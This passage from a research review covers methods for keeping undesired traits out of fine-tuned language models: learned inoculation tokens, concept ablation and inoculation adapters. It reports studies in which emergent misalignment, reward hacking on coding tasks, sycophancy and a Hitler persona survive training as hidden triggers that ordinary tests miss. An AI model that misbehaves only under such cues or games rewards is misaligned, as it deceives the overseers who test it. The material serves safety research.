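The token's meaning explains only part of the benefit. In some control runs, the documents said the mode made the AI talk about baking or the Golden Gate Bridge, or that it changed nothing. These controls still reduced misalignment on the wider tests by 13 percentage points on average, compared with 20 for documents about unsafe behaviour. Much of the protection may therefore come from the model linking whatever it learns to an unusual context. The behaviour would then remain in the model. Consistent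 with this, prompts that mentioned "quarantine mode" in ordinary words brought some of it back.

The method was also sensitive to its settings. Increasing the special text from 300 million to 1.8 billion tokens weakened protection, and risky advice rose to 38%. The same recipe was unreliable on a 30-billion-parameter model. On a 550-billion-parameter model, it reduced misalignment on the wider tests but did not reduce risky advice. In reinforcement learning that rewarded only dangerous advice, the version with the most varied documents kept misalignment near zero in every run, while inoculation prompting did not. When the reward also covered following instructions, inoculation prompting did better.

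*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) trains far fewer parameters. It builds on *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), which freezes the model, adds a word to its vocabulary and trains only that word's embedding, the vector that represents it. Africa and Holmes train two vectors for each new token, one for when it appears in the input and one for when the model outputs it, which together take up about 20 kilobytes.

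The training material is about a thousand requests, each with one answer that shows the undesired trait and one that does not. From these the researchers make questions that use the new word, such as whether an answer contains it or which of two answers contains more of it. They then minimise

L(e, u) = −E[log P(a | q; θ, e, u)] + λ Σ max(0, ‖w‖ − m)²

In this formula, q is a question, a is its correct answer, θ is the frozen model, and e and u are the two new vectors. The last term, summed over both vectors w, penalises any vector longer than m, the median vector length in the existing vocabulary. This term has weight λ = 0.1.

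The developer then runs the fine-tuning that the token is meant to make safe. Every harmful example has the new token alone as its system prompt, and half of the training examples are clean ones without it. The developer trains a LoRA adapter on this data while keeping the two vectors frozen, then deletes the vectors before deployment. After that, the tokenizer can't produce the new token, whatever a user types.

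The researchers tested this on Qwen, Gemma and OLMo models of 27 to 32 billion parameters. The comparison method used an English prompt with clean examples mixed in. After Qwen was fine-tuned on dangerous sports advice, typing the English prompt made it give misaligned answers 32% of the time with the comparison method and 0.1% of the time with the learned token. Across the main tasks where the test was informative, the rates were 12 to 32% with the comparison method and at most 8% with the learned token. Without such a prompt, both methods let through about the same amount of bad advice.

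Each answer in the main datasets also included historical background, which represented a desired behaviour. After training with the token, Qwen and Gemma included this background at least as often as after training with the English prompt. OLMo included it in only 15 to 49% of answers with the token, compared with about 50% with the English prompt. On the sports data, an inoculation adapter made the English prompt less effective on two of the three models and stopped them from learning to include historical background.

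Results on other behaviours were mixed. The token reduced Qwen's score for gaming evaluation metrics from 78.4 to 15.4 out of 100. But it reduced Qwen's rate of agreement with wrong mathematics answers only to 27.4%, from 29.8% after direct fine-tuning, while the English prompt reduced it to 17.7%. On OLMo, harassment was higher with either kind of inoculation than with none.

A new token was not enough without training. In a control, the researchers gave the new token the vectors of the word "thing" and skipped the training on questions. Typing "thing" then brought the bad advice back on Qwen and Gemma almost as strongly as the token did. In the sports and finance experiments, no ordinary text they tried affected the model's activations in a similar way to a trained token. But the behaviour returned when the researchers restored the token's deleted vectors. The fine-tuned model had still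 learned to give dangerous advice, and deleting the token only made that behaviour hard to trigger. Security vectors, by contrast, are meant to keep the model from learning the behaviour at all.

### Removing the direction instead

Concept ablation fine-tuning, introduced by Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), takes the opposite approach to preventative steering. It removes the undesired direction during training, so the model has to fit the data without it. For a direction u of length 1, the operation is

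h′ = h − (h · u)u

which deletes whatever part of the activation lies along u. The developer stops doing this after training. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, report that the method reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code about tenfold on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and sixfold on Mistral-Small-24B. Finding the directions takes work: *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* notes that a person has to interpret features inside each model, and that nobody has shown the method to work across many model families.

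Adding a direction and deleting it can both work because each removes the benefit of learning it. Adding the direction gives the model the trait already, while deleting it means any shift along that direction disappears before affecting the answer. Subtracting a fixed amount instead lets the model lower its loss by learning to put that amount back. Drake and Eberstadt saw a result consistent with this when they steered Qwen2.5 away from a misaligned persona during training on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers rose from about 24% to 50%, while steering in random directions caused no increase. They also warn that removing a direction may help only when the persona is a shortcut for learning the task, as it seems to be for insecure code.

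Deletion can also block learning beyond the misalignment it targets. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) deleted a small group of persona directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while deleting random directions had no effect. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in its training data. This is harmless if the data teaches only bad advice, but the result does not show that the model could have learned something useful from the same examples.

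A related method, *BLOCK-EM* (2026), penalises a model for strengthening a chosen set of internal features. It reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% across six kinds of data without harming task performance. With prolonged fine-tuning, misalignment came back, apparently through other features or layers.

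## Inoculation adapters

An inoculation prompt protects poorly when it cannot make the original model show the undesired trait, and a steering vector has much the same weakness. An adapter avoids this weakness because it can be trained to produce a behaviour that the model refuses to show or has never learned.

Riché and colleagues at the Center on Long-Term Risk used adapters of this kind to carry undesired traits during fine-tuning. The user's data teaches both a desired and an undesired trait, and the inoculation adapter is meant to stop only the undesired one from spreading to other prompts.

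### Two adapters, trained in turn

The method has three stages:

1. Train a LoRA adapter on examples that show only the undesired trait. This is the inoculation adapter.
2. Freeze it, attach a new LoRA adapter for the task, and train this task adapter on the user's data with both attached.
3. Discard the inoculation adapter and deploy the model with the task adapter.

During the second stage, a layer computes

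h = W₀x + B_IA A_IA x + B_task A_task x

where W₀ is the backbone's matrix, and A and B are the small matrices of the two adapters. Training changes only A_task and B_task. At deployment, the middle term disappears.

Inoculation adapters differ from security vectors mainly in where the model learns the task. Zhou and colleagues update the backbone, whereas Riché and colleagues keep it fixed and put everything learned from the user's data into the task adapter. The inoculation adapter therefore always works with the same backbone, though its inputs can still change because the task adapter alters the outputs of earlier layers. The plain inoculation adapter has no equivalent of the preparation phase or the KL penalty that Zhou and colleagues used.

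In their main experiments, Riché and colleagues typically used about 5,000 training examples from a different source than the task data, whereas Zhou and colleagues mostly used 100 from the same source as the harmful data.

The inoculation adapters paper presents the method as a development of inoculation prompting and preventative steering. It does not cite the security vectors paper, although the two methods share their central step. The idea for inoculation adapters came from Daniel Tan, who also worked on inoculation prompting, but his first experiments with adapters gave no positive results.

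If the adapter protects the model by making the undesired behaviour easy to predict, the loss at the start of the second stage should be lower than in direct fine-tuning. Riché and colleagues found that it was. The work on security vectors does not include this check. A lower loss does not prove that the gradient for the undesired trait has shrunk relative to the rest. With AdamW, the version of Adam they used, the protection depends on that relative size. It should stay small while the model is still learning the desired trait, which every example also contains, but this is an inference.

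An adapter contains no message that the behaviour is acceptable in this situation, so inoculation can evidently work without one, at least when the training answers are fixed. One explanation of inoculation prompting is that it works because the prompt contains such a message.

### Gates that weaken the adapter

With the plain adapter, the model tends to lose some of the desired trait. In a comment on *inoculation adapters improve upon inoculation prompting*, an online summary of the work, one of the researchers explains that the task adapter learns the desired trait as conditional on the undesired one. Discarding the inoculation adapter then removes part of what the desired trait depends on.

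A reader suggested letting the inoculation adapter keep learning slowly during the second stage. The researcher recalled trying this in one set-up, where it hardly improved suppression and greatly reduced the desired trait. The team instead kept the adapter frozen and added trainable gates that can reduce its effect.

In the gated inoculation adapter, the gate for a layer is

g(x) = σ(Wx + b)

and the inoculation adapter contributes

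Δ(x) = B_IA (g(x) ⊙ A_IA x)

Here x is the layer's input for one token, and W and b are the gate's trainable parameters. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists element by element. An adapter of rank r first reduces its input to r numbers, and the gate scales each of them separately. If Wx + b is 2.2 for one of these numbers, the gate multiplies that number by 0.9. If it is −2.2, the gate multiplies the number by 0.1.

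All gates start half open. They train with the task adapter but at 30 times its learning rate, so that they settle first. They increase the inoculation adapter's parameter count by about 5%. Because the gates are trained to reduce the loss on the user's data, they should open where the inoculation adapter helps predict that data and close where it makes prediction worse. A gate that closes too far would leave more of the undesired trait for the task adapter to learn.

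The complementary-gated inoculation adapter also turns down the task adapter wherever the inoculation adapter is active:

Δ(x) = B_IA (g(x) ⊙ A_IA x) + B_task ((1 − g(x)) ⊙ A_task x)

Each adapted weight matrix in a layer has its own gate. When the gate value for a token and component is 0.9, that component of the inoculation adapter contributes 90% of its usual amount, and the matching component of the task adapter contributes 10%. The token's gradient for that task adapter component also shrinks to a tenth. The task adapter therefore learns mainly from tokens and components for which the inoculation adapter is nearly off.

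The formula also implies that removing the gates returns the task adapter to full strength, so a component that trained behind a gate at 0.5 contributes twice as much after deployment. This applies to everything the task adapter has learned, wanted or unwanted. It may partly explain why this variant keeps more of the desired trait and suppresses less of the undesired one, but this too is an inference.

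### One set-up from data to result

In the set-up with French extreme-sports advice, Riché and colleagues wanted the model to answer in French without becoming misaligned. The task data were 5,000 reckless answers that GPT-4.1 had translated.

The data for the inoculation adapter came from 5,000 conversations in UltraChat, a general chat dataset. Qwen3-32B rewrote the answers to make them severely misaligned. The conversations were unrelated to the sports data, and the rewriting was not meant to teach French. An automatic filter removed refusals, repetitive openings and answers that showed too little of the intended trait.

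They then trained a rank-32 inoculation adapter on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for one pass over the UltraChat data, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. They froze this adapter, attached a new task adapter, and trained the new one on the French sports advice with the same settings. For comparison, they trained one model directly on the same reckless advice and another on harmless French answers that GPT-4.1 had written. The second model shows what a developer could achieve with clean data, which the method assumes is unavailable.

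After discarding the inoculation adapter, the researchers asked the model 48 questions from earlier research on emergent misalignment, ten times each. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for harmfulness. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored above 50 for coherence and above 70 for harmfulness.

The plain and gated adapters reduced misalignment more than inoculation prompting and kept a similar amount of French. The complementary-gated adapter did about as well as inoculation prompting. The confidence intervals for this set-up are probably too narrow, because they treat all 480 answers as independent even though there are ten answers to each question.

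### Nine set-ups on one scale

Riché and colleagues repeated the comparison with other models and traits. In the table, "misalignment" means emergent misalignment, and the last two columns list the sources of the training data.

| Model | Desired trait | Undesired trait | Inoculation data | Task data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Stating confidence levels | Poetic style | ORPO-DPO mix | Alpaca |
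| Llama-3.1-70B | Citing academic sources | Misalignment | UltraChat | Bad medical advice |
| OLMo-2-32B | Technical terms | Misalignment | UltraChat | Risky financial advice |
| Qwen2.5-7B | French | Capital letters | UltraChat | Alpaca |
| Qwen2.5-7B | French | Misalignment | UltraChat | Extreme-sports advice |
| Qwen3-32B | Advertising products | Misalignment | UltraChat | Extreme-sports advice |
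| Llama-3.1-70B | French | Writing in a cipher | UltraChat | Alpaca |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Capital letters | Hate speech | UltraChat | Alpaca |
| Gemma-2-27B (base) | Capital letters | Sycophancy | UltraChat | Sycophancy examples |

Raw scores are hard to average across such different traits, so the researchers put each set-up on a common scale. If D is how much of the desired trait a model shows and U how much of the undesired one, the normalised scores are

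D′ = (D_method − D_original) / (D_clean − D_original)

U′ = (U_method − U_original) / (U_direct − U_original)

"Original" refers to the model before fine-tuning, "clean" to training on harmless data and "direct" to direct fine-tuning. If the original model never answers in French, but does so 90% of the time after clean training and 60% of the time with a given method, the method's D′ is 0.67. If the original model gives no misaligned answers, but 20% are misaligned after direct fine-tuning and 4% with the method, its U′ is 0.2. An ideal method would have a D′ of 1 and a U′ of 0.

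The researchers set any value below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1. This stops one extreme result from dominating the average, but a method that made a model more misaligned than direct fine-tuning would get the same U′ as one that did nothing.

They compared the adapters with inoculation prompting, preventative steering, concept ablation and KL regularisation. KL regularisation penalises changes in the model's predictions on neutral text during fine-tuning and does not target a particular trait.

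On average, the plain adapter suppressed the undesired trait the most, but it kept less of the desired trait than inoculation prompting or preventative steering. The gated adapter kept about as much of the desired trait as preventative steering and suppressed the undesired one more strongly. The complementary-gated adapter kept about as much of the desired trait as direct fine-tuning and suppressed the undesired one about as strongly as preventative steering. Concept ablation and KL regularisation were worse than the adapters at combining suppression of the undesired trait with retention of the desired one, and KL regularisation was the weakest overall. Riché and colleagues attribute this partly to the fact that KL regularisation restricts the spread of both traits alike.

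The researchers conclude that they cannot say how much better, if at all, the adapters are than inoculation prompting or preventative steering. Results varied greatly between the nine set-ups, and with so few, the confidence intervals for the averages are wide.

The comparison favoured the other methods in one respect. In the four misalignment set-ups, the researchers tried three inoculation prompts, one of which they had already picked from ten candidates, and reported the best. They chose among steering vectors in the same way, and for KL regularisation they used the best of three strengths in each set-up. For the inoculation adapter, they used the first training dataset they made in each set-up.

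Other choices favoured the adapters. The researchers designed three of the nine set-ups to be hard for inoculation prompts. Even in the misalignment set-ups, two of the three prompts often failed to bring out the trait, and Wichers and colleagues had found that prompts that bring out a trait more strongly tend to protect better. The researchers also changed concept ablation from its original form by using the inoculation adapter to find the directions to remove.

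In an earlier version of the paper, which covered twelve set-ups, the plain adapter's results were more mixed. In three misalignment set-ups (medical, financial and extreme-sports advice), it offered about the same trade-off as inoculation prompting. The researchers suggest that the desired traits may be too closely entangled with misalignment here, though they have no direct evidence for this. The adapter's advantage on misalignment may also be smaller in larger models, since these three set-ups used models of 32 to 70 billion parameters and the French one used a 7-billion-parameter model. However, the traits differed too, so model size may not be the reason.

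### Traits that prompts cannot bring out

The three set-ups designed to be hard for prompts test the main reason for using an adapter. In the first, the undesired trait was a new ability, writing in a cipher the model did not know. The cipher moves the first letter of each word forward by 7 places in the alphabet, the second by 8, the third by 9, and so on, with the shift returning to zero after 20. For example, "chat" becomes "jpjd".

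The task data were 50,000 French answers written in this cipher. Riché and colleagues wanted Llama-3.1-70B to learn to answer in French without learning the cipher. An inoculation prompt that explained the rule did not enable the original model to follow it, and training with that prompt did not stop the model from learning the cipher. With each of the three inoculation adapters, the model learned to answer in French but did not reliably learn the cipher, even though the task data contained no unencoded French. The frozen adapter presumably did the encoding, so the task adapter only had to learn to answer in French.

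The cipher was hard to learn even without a defence. After direct fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, the decoded French scored close to 0 on a scale from 0 to 1. It scored about 0.05 after 15,000 examples and a little over 0.20 after 50,000. The adapters therefore prevented the early stages of an ability, and might not work as well on one that a model learns quickly.

The second set-up used hate speech as the undesired trait and writing in capital letters as the desired one. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refuses to write hate speech even when prompted to. The researchers generated the hateful examples with a version of Qwen3-32B that does not refuse. All three adapters suppressed the hate speech, but inoculation prompting did not.

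The third set-up used the base version of Gemma-2-27B, which follows instructions unreliably because it has had no instruction tuning. The data taught it to write in capital letters and to agree with users' mistaken opinions. An inoculation adapter trained on such a model may learn to follow instructions as well as to be sycophantic. To prevent this, the researchers first trained a temporary adapter to follow instructions and kept it attached while they trained the inoculation adapter.

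All three inoculation adapters were among the best methods in each of these set-ups. Preventative steering also did well in two of them. It needs examples of the model showing the trait, but the usual quality filter removed them all, so Riché and colleagues relaxed the filter to test the method. Concept ablation did slightly better than inoculation prompting, which was among the weakest.

### Matched and unrelated training data

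Ideally, a provider would train one inoculation adapter for a trait and use it for many customers. That works only if the adapter's training data can come from a different source than the customer's data. To test this, Riché and colleagues trained a second set of adapters on matched data for the first six set-ups in the table. They took the questions from the task data and had a model rewrite the answers to show only the undesired trait.

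They measured how much of the increase in the undesired trait each adapter prevented:

(U_direct − U_method) / (U_direct − U_original)

This measure is 1 if the trait does not increase and 0 if the adapter has no effect. The matched adapters did not suppress the trait significantly more than the ones trained on unrelated conversations, either in individual set-ups or on average. The same was true of the gated version.

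This seems to conflict with the results for security vectors, where an adapter trained on AdvBench protected only partly against red-team data. But AdvBench answers are unusually uniform, while the unrelated conversations here were varied and far more numerous, so variety may matter more than a match in subject. The experiments here used only varied collections, and a systematic test is left to later work.

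The test also varied only the questions and the style of the data. In each set-up, both adapters learned the trait the researchers wanted to suppress, so a provider would still have to know in advance which trait to target.

### What happens to general ability

Riché and colleagues measured ability by how much of the desired trait the model kept and how coherent its answers were. For coherence, they averaged a judge model's ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. Many studies instead count the answers rated above a threshold, which can hide small losses in coherence.

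With the plain and gated adapters, answers were about as coherent as after training on clean data, or more so. The complementary-gated adapter produced less coherent answers than clean training in three of the nine set-ups. None of the three adapters made answers clearly less coherent than direct fine-tuning did, so the low rates of undesired behaviour are not a result of the models writing nonsense.

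They ran no general benchmark such as MMLU. The task adapter affects every answer, so it could make the model less knowledgeable or worse at reasoning even if its answers remained coherent. The backbone does not change, which limits this risk.

### Results from other groups

The loss of desired traits was much worse when Africa and Holmes tested the plain adapter on newer models. In their sports data, the desired trait was including historical background. The table shows how dangerous the models' sports advice was, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how often their answers included the background, both averaged over three runs. The last row is for a method that combines an inoculation prompt with some clean examples.

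| Method | Danger: Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-4-31B | OLMo-3.1-32B | Background: Qwen | Gemma | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.43 | 89.7% | 94.5% | 49.5% |
| Inoculation prompt | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 19.3% | 14.3% | 25.8% |
| Inoculation adapter | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 2.5% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| Prompt with clean examples | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 96.2% | 77.0% | 48.5% |

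The inoculation adapter made the advice much less dangerous on Qwen and Gemma, but it did better than an ordinary inoculation prompt only on OLMo. On all three models, it almost completely prevented the desired trait from carrying over. The learning rate was a tenth of the one Riché and colleagues normally used, but slow learning alone cannot explain the result, because direct fine-tuning at the same rate taught Qwen and Gemma to include the background in about 90% of answers or more. The result is consistent with the task adapter having learned the desired trait as conditional on the undesired one. Africa and Holmes's comparison did not include the gated variants, which are meant to address this problem.

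The last row of the table points to another possible remedy, from *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026), which Riché co-wrote. The method uses a small set of examples that show the desired trait without the undesired one. In the main version, these make up 5% of the data but are repeated often enough to make up 25% of training. These examples have varied prompts that do not ask for the undesired trait, while all other examples have the inoculation prompt. Across six set-ups, this kept more of the desired trait on average than ordinary inoculation prompting and let less of the undesired trait through. It did not harm general capabilities.

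Riché and colleagues suggest that a developer could do something similar with an adapter by switching it off for clean examples. The task adapter would then sometimes be trained on the desired trait without the inoculation adapter, which should make it less dependent on that adapter. Someone would have to identify the clean examples. Dymkiewicz and colleagues found that treating contaminated examples as clean left the model with much more of the undesired trait, while inoculating clean examples by mistake made little difference. If the same holds for adapters, the developer should leave the inoculation adapter on when it is unclear whether an example is clean.

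*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* includes a test on longer tasks. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on records of AI systems solving coding problems over many steps. Half of the records involved cheating, and a fifth of those were labelled. The researchers trained an inoculation adapter on the labelled cheating records, froze it, and trained a second adapter on the unlabelled data, about 44% of which showed cheating. On 99 new problems, the resulting model cheated less than about 5% of the time.

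However, that low rate is weak evidence for the inoculation adapter, because a control model whose two adapters both learned from all the data also cheated less than about 5% of the time after the researchers removed one. They also trained only one model for each method. Overall, they found that their own method, which trains both adapters together, did better than a frozen inoculation adapter.

*Inoculation adapters improve upon inoculation prompting* says that nobody has yet studied how the adapters affect reinforcement learning, but that they will probably distort the model's exploration much as inoculation prompts do.

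## Whether the behaviour is gone or waits for a trigger

Most of the tests described so far use ordinary prompts. A low rate of bad answers in these tests may mean that the model never learned the undesired behaviour, or that it learned to misbehave only under the conditions of training. If every harmful example came with an inoculation prompt, the rule "misbehave when this prompt is present" fits the data as well as "always misbehave". A model that follows the narrower rule will pass any test that leaves the prompt out.

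Such a model would be safe if nothing in normal use resembled the training conditions. The worry is hidden triggers, which are prompts that do not ask for the undesired behaviour but bring it out in a model that otherwise seems clean.

### Misalignment that ordinary tests miss

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, looked for hidden triggers after three common remedies for emergent misalignment: diluting the bad data with good data, training on good data afterwards, and inoculation prompting. They asked each model eight open-ended questions, 100 times each, then repeated the test with wording or formatting that resembled the training data.

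In one dilution experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but when the researchers gave the questions a maritime theme, it gave misaligned answers to three of them 1.4%, 4.3% and 8.7% of the time.

The effect was larger with insecure code. The table shows how often models gave misaligned answers with and without a cue from the training data. The cue was an instruction to format the answer as code in the first three rows, and a statement that the request had an educational purpose in the last.

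| Training | Model | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chats | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |

With the cue, the models misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code. Later training on good data left very little of this behaviour in GPT-4o, so it worked much better than dilution here. It may work less well when it covers only some of the model's uses. Dubiński and colleagues cite the reward-hacking experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which safety training on chat-like prompts removed misalignment from chat-like tests but left up to 70% of it on some tests where the model acted as an agent.

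To test inoculation prompting, researchers trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a prompt describing an evil assistant. The models later gave misaligned answers under system prompts that only asked for truthfulness or bluntness. The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. Across all the system prompts tested, including the inoculation prompt, the rate of misaligned answers reached 31%.

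Another dataset mixed 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography with 3,000 harmless examples. The 90 questions shared an unusual formatting instruction, which the researchers kept in the tests. Models trained without inoculation gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time. Seven of ten inoculated models did so at most 1% of the time when they had no system prompt, but restoring the inoculation prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%.

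Other prompts also brought back the Hitler persona, including some that shared only a few words with the inoculation prompt and some that meant the opposite. The results varied widely between training runs. One loosely similar prompt had no effect on some models and made others claim to be Hitler 90% of the time. A different inoculation prompt suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar prompts brought it back. The wording of an inoculation prompt can therefore matter a great deal, and developers would struggle to predict its effects.

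Stronger protection may come with stronger triggers. In a small experiment that Dubiński and colleagues cite, Bejjani trained a 1-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice and found that the prompts that best prevented misalignment also brought it out most strongly when reused.

The problem was smaller when the training answers came from the model itself, as they do in reinforcement learning. Dubiński's team trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, using an inoculation prompt that asked for them. Afterwards, that prompt produced misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. In the second case, harmless prompts of a similar form no longer had any effect. Training on a model's own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B.

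Including written reasoning in the training data also lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's rate under the inoculation prompt, from 18.4% to 3.1%, though empty reasoning tags alone lowered it to 6.3%. These findings may partly explain why inoculation prompting has worked well in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, but the researchers did not test reinforcement learning directly.

Hidden triggers are a particular problem for a provider that fine-tunes on customers' data. To find a trigger, the provider has to test the model with cues from the harmful examples, but it may not know that the data contains such examples.

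### How much a change of context explains

Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, asked how much of the benefit of inoculation prompting comes from training with one prompt and testing with another. They recreated seven experiments from the papers that introduced the method and added a control whose training prompt was unrelated to the traits in the data. One such prompt stated a fact about Venus. Such a prompt can't supply the undesired trait, so any protection it gives must come from something else, most likely the change of prompt.

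Irrelevant prompts suppressed at least one trait in five of the seven experiments. The effect was strong when the researchers taught pairs of styles such as French and playfulness, and moderate for bad medical advice, insecure code, reward hacking and toxic replies. In the experiment with Spanish and capital letters, irrelevant prompts made the traits carry over more. The seventh experiment was inconclusive.

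Models trained on insecure code with Qwen's default system prompt showed much less emergent misalignment when tested with a different neutral prompt. A researcher who changes the prompt between training and testing may therefore credit a defence with a reduction that the new prompt would have caused on its own.

Riché and Warncke also replaced the single inoculation prompt with many rephrasings, often thousands, so that the model could not tie what it learned to one wording. In two pairs of styles, a single prompt had almost entirely suppressed the desired trait, and rephrasing restored it while the undesired trait stayed low. In most of the other experiments, the undesired trait came back too. With insecure code, rephrasing eliminated the protection against misalignment.

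Rephrasing is an imperfect test because it may also weaken any real protection an inoculation prompt gives. The researchers trained only one model for each result and could not say how much of the benefit comes from the change of context. They think most of the effect is specific to the undesired trait when inoculation prompting works well.

### A condition that no user can type

A user can partly recreate an inoculation prompt by typing similar words. Riché and colleagues argue that inoculation adapters avoid this. If a model has learned to misbehave only when a particular set of weights is attached, a user can't recreate that condition by typing.

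This is a good reason to expect fewer triggers, but the model may still have learned something harmful. Riché and colleagues suggest that whatever the task adapter still learns of the undesired trait builds on the inoculation adapter and stops working without it. If so, some of the behaviour could remain in the task adapter without normally having any effect. A prompt might still trigger it by shifting the model's activations much as the inoculation adapter did. Only testing can show whether any prompt does this.

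Comparing the fine-tuned model with the original model, with the same inoculation adapter attached to both, would test whether the adapter triggers undesired behaviour learned during fine-tuning. If the fine-tuned model behaved worse, its task adapter would have learned something harmful that depends on the inoculation adapter. Testing only the fine-tuned model would not show this, because the inoculation adapter produces the undesired behaviour by itself.

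### Searching for triggers in inoculation adapters

Riché and colleagues searched for hidden triggers in three set-ups where inoculation prompting creates them. In one, the model learned to answer in French from data that was also in capital letters. In the other two, the undesired behaviour was the reckless extreme-sports advice, and the desired trait was French or advertising. The researchers tested the models with six categories of system prompt, none of which asked for the undesired behaviour.

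| Category | What the system prompt does |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing; the researchers add no system prompt |
| Irrelevant | Gives the model an unrelated role |
| Structure | Follows the sentence pattern of the inoculation prompt with different content |
| Negated | Tells the model not to show the undesired behaviour |
| Keyword | Uses a striking word from the inoculation prompt in a harmless sense |
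| In-domain | Gives the model a role related to the training data |

The "none" and "irrelevant" categories serve as baselines. The other four had acted as triggers in the work by Dubiński's team.

A prompt can also affect a model that has had no fine-tuning. To correct for this, the researchers define the strength of a trigger as

S = [U(P, trained) − U(N, trained)] − [U(P, original) − U(N, original)]

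where U is how much of the undesired trait a model shows, P is the prompt under test and N is a neutral prompt. Suppose P raises misaligned answers from 2% to 12% in the trained model and from 1% to 4% in the original. The strength is then 10 − 3 = 7 percentage points. They report the uncorrected scores but show the original model alongside the trained ones, so that readers can make the comparison.

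After inoculation prompting, prompts from all four test categories triggered undesired behaviour. With the plain inoculation adapter, the researchers found no new triggers in any of the three set-ups. Keyword prompts slightly increased the use of capital letters, but they also did so in the original model. The gated adapter had a few weak triggers in the capital-letters set-up. The complementary-gated adapter had clear triggers in both that set-up and the French sports one, though much weaker than those left by inoculation prompting.

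The gated variants keep more of the desired trait but have more triggers, so a developer has to weigh one against the other. The extra triggers may arise because the gates respond to the text. Whatever the task adapter learns of the undesired trait while a gate is nearly closed may become tied to features of the text that a user could reproduce. This explanation is an inference, and the researchers did not test it.

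The results for the plain adapter were slightly less clear-cut in two further set-ups. In the first, the undesired trait was a poetic style. Prompts about creative writing already made the original model more poetic, and this effect was slightly stronger after training with either an inoculation prompt or an inoculation adapter, which may be a mild trigger. In the second, which used risky financial advice, inoculation prompting again created several triggers.

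The plain adapter defends against unprompted misbehaviour, but a model trained with it still shows the undesired trait when a user directly asks for it. Direct requests also worked after training with the other adapters and, to a lesser extent, after training on clean data, so the researchers suspect that any fine-tuning weakens refusals.

### An automated search

Prompts that people write in advance can cover only the triggers they think of. Riché and colleagues therefore also used Petri, a tool in which one language model, the auditor, prompts another and adapts its prompts to the responses. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor and told it the undesired trait and the subject of the training data, but instructed it not to prompt for either directly.

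The audit covered the two extreme-sports set-ups. For each set-up, Claude held 20 ten-turn conversations with each of four models: one fine-tuned directly, one trained with an inoculation prompt, one with the plain adapter and one with the gated adapter. The researchers pooled the 50 user prompts that had drawn the most worrying answers from each model, then gave every prompt in the pool to every model.

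These prompts did not make the models trained with plain or gated adapters significantly more misaligned than the original model. The researchers call this weak evidence that hidden triggers are absent or much rarer. Each model answered each prompt only once, and the comparison uses the average, so a trigger that worked with only one or two prompts would barely change the result. Claude did not question the model with the complementary-gated adapter, which had the clearest triggers in the earlier test.

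### Adapters with another trait or none

If the protection came just from training with an adapter attached and then removing it, any adapter would work. Riché and colleagues tested this in all nine of their set-ups with two control adapters. One had random weights, scaled to the same overall size as the inoculation adapter's. The other carried an unrelated trait, such as misalignment when the trait to suppress was capital letters.

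Models trained with the random adapter behaved much like directly fine-tuned ones in every set-up, so attaching extra weights is not enough to reduce the undesired trait. The unrelated adapter reduced that trait in several set-ups, though significantly less than the matching adapter did, and it also reduced the desired trait.

That second result resembles what Riché and Warncke found with irrelevant prompts. An adapter for an unrelated trait should not make the undesired behaviour much easier to predict, yet the model still kept less of what it had learned once the adapter was removed. The researchers think the model may have tied both traits to the adapter's presence. If so, part of the protection from a matching adapter probably works the same way. But the two traits may not be fully unrelated. An adapter trained on one kind of unusual answer could make other unusual answers somewhat more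 likely, which would provide some ordinary inoculation.

Tying a harmful behaviour to an adapter that is later deleted is safer than tying it to a phrase, as long as no prompt can imitate the adapter. The tests so far support this condition for the plain adapter, but they cover few models and a limited range of prompts.

The evidence for security vectors is weaker. Zhou and colleagues did not vary the system prompt or format to look for hidden triggers. Their main test used harmful requests from the same source as the harmful training data, so it would have detected a model that had learned to comply only with requests of that kind. But it could have missed a model that complied only when a request came with some other feature of the customer's data, such as a particular template.

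### Narrowing the triggers of an inoculation prompt

Developers who can't attach an adapter, for example because they train through a commercial interface, may still be able to use an inoculation prompt in a way that leaves fewer prompts able to trigger the undesired trait. One method is stratified inoculation prompting, from Dymkiewicz and colleagues. As described earlier, it repeats a small set of clean examples under varied prompts, including negations of the inoculation prompt, and gives the inoculation prompt to all the other examples. The model is therefore trained on many contexts in which the desired trait appears without the undesired one, which should make wording similar to the inoculation prompt less likely to trigger the undesired trait.

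The researchers measured how much of the undesired trait appeared under six kinds of prompt, similar to the categories used for inoculation adapters, that did not ask for it. The table gives scores from 0 to 100, averaged over three training runs. The share of distinct examples that were clean was 5% in the first two columns of results and 100% in the last.

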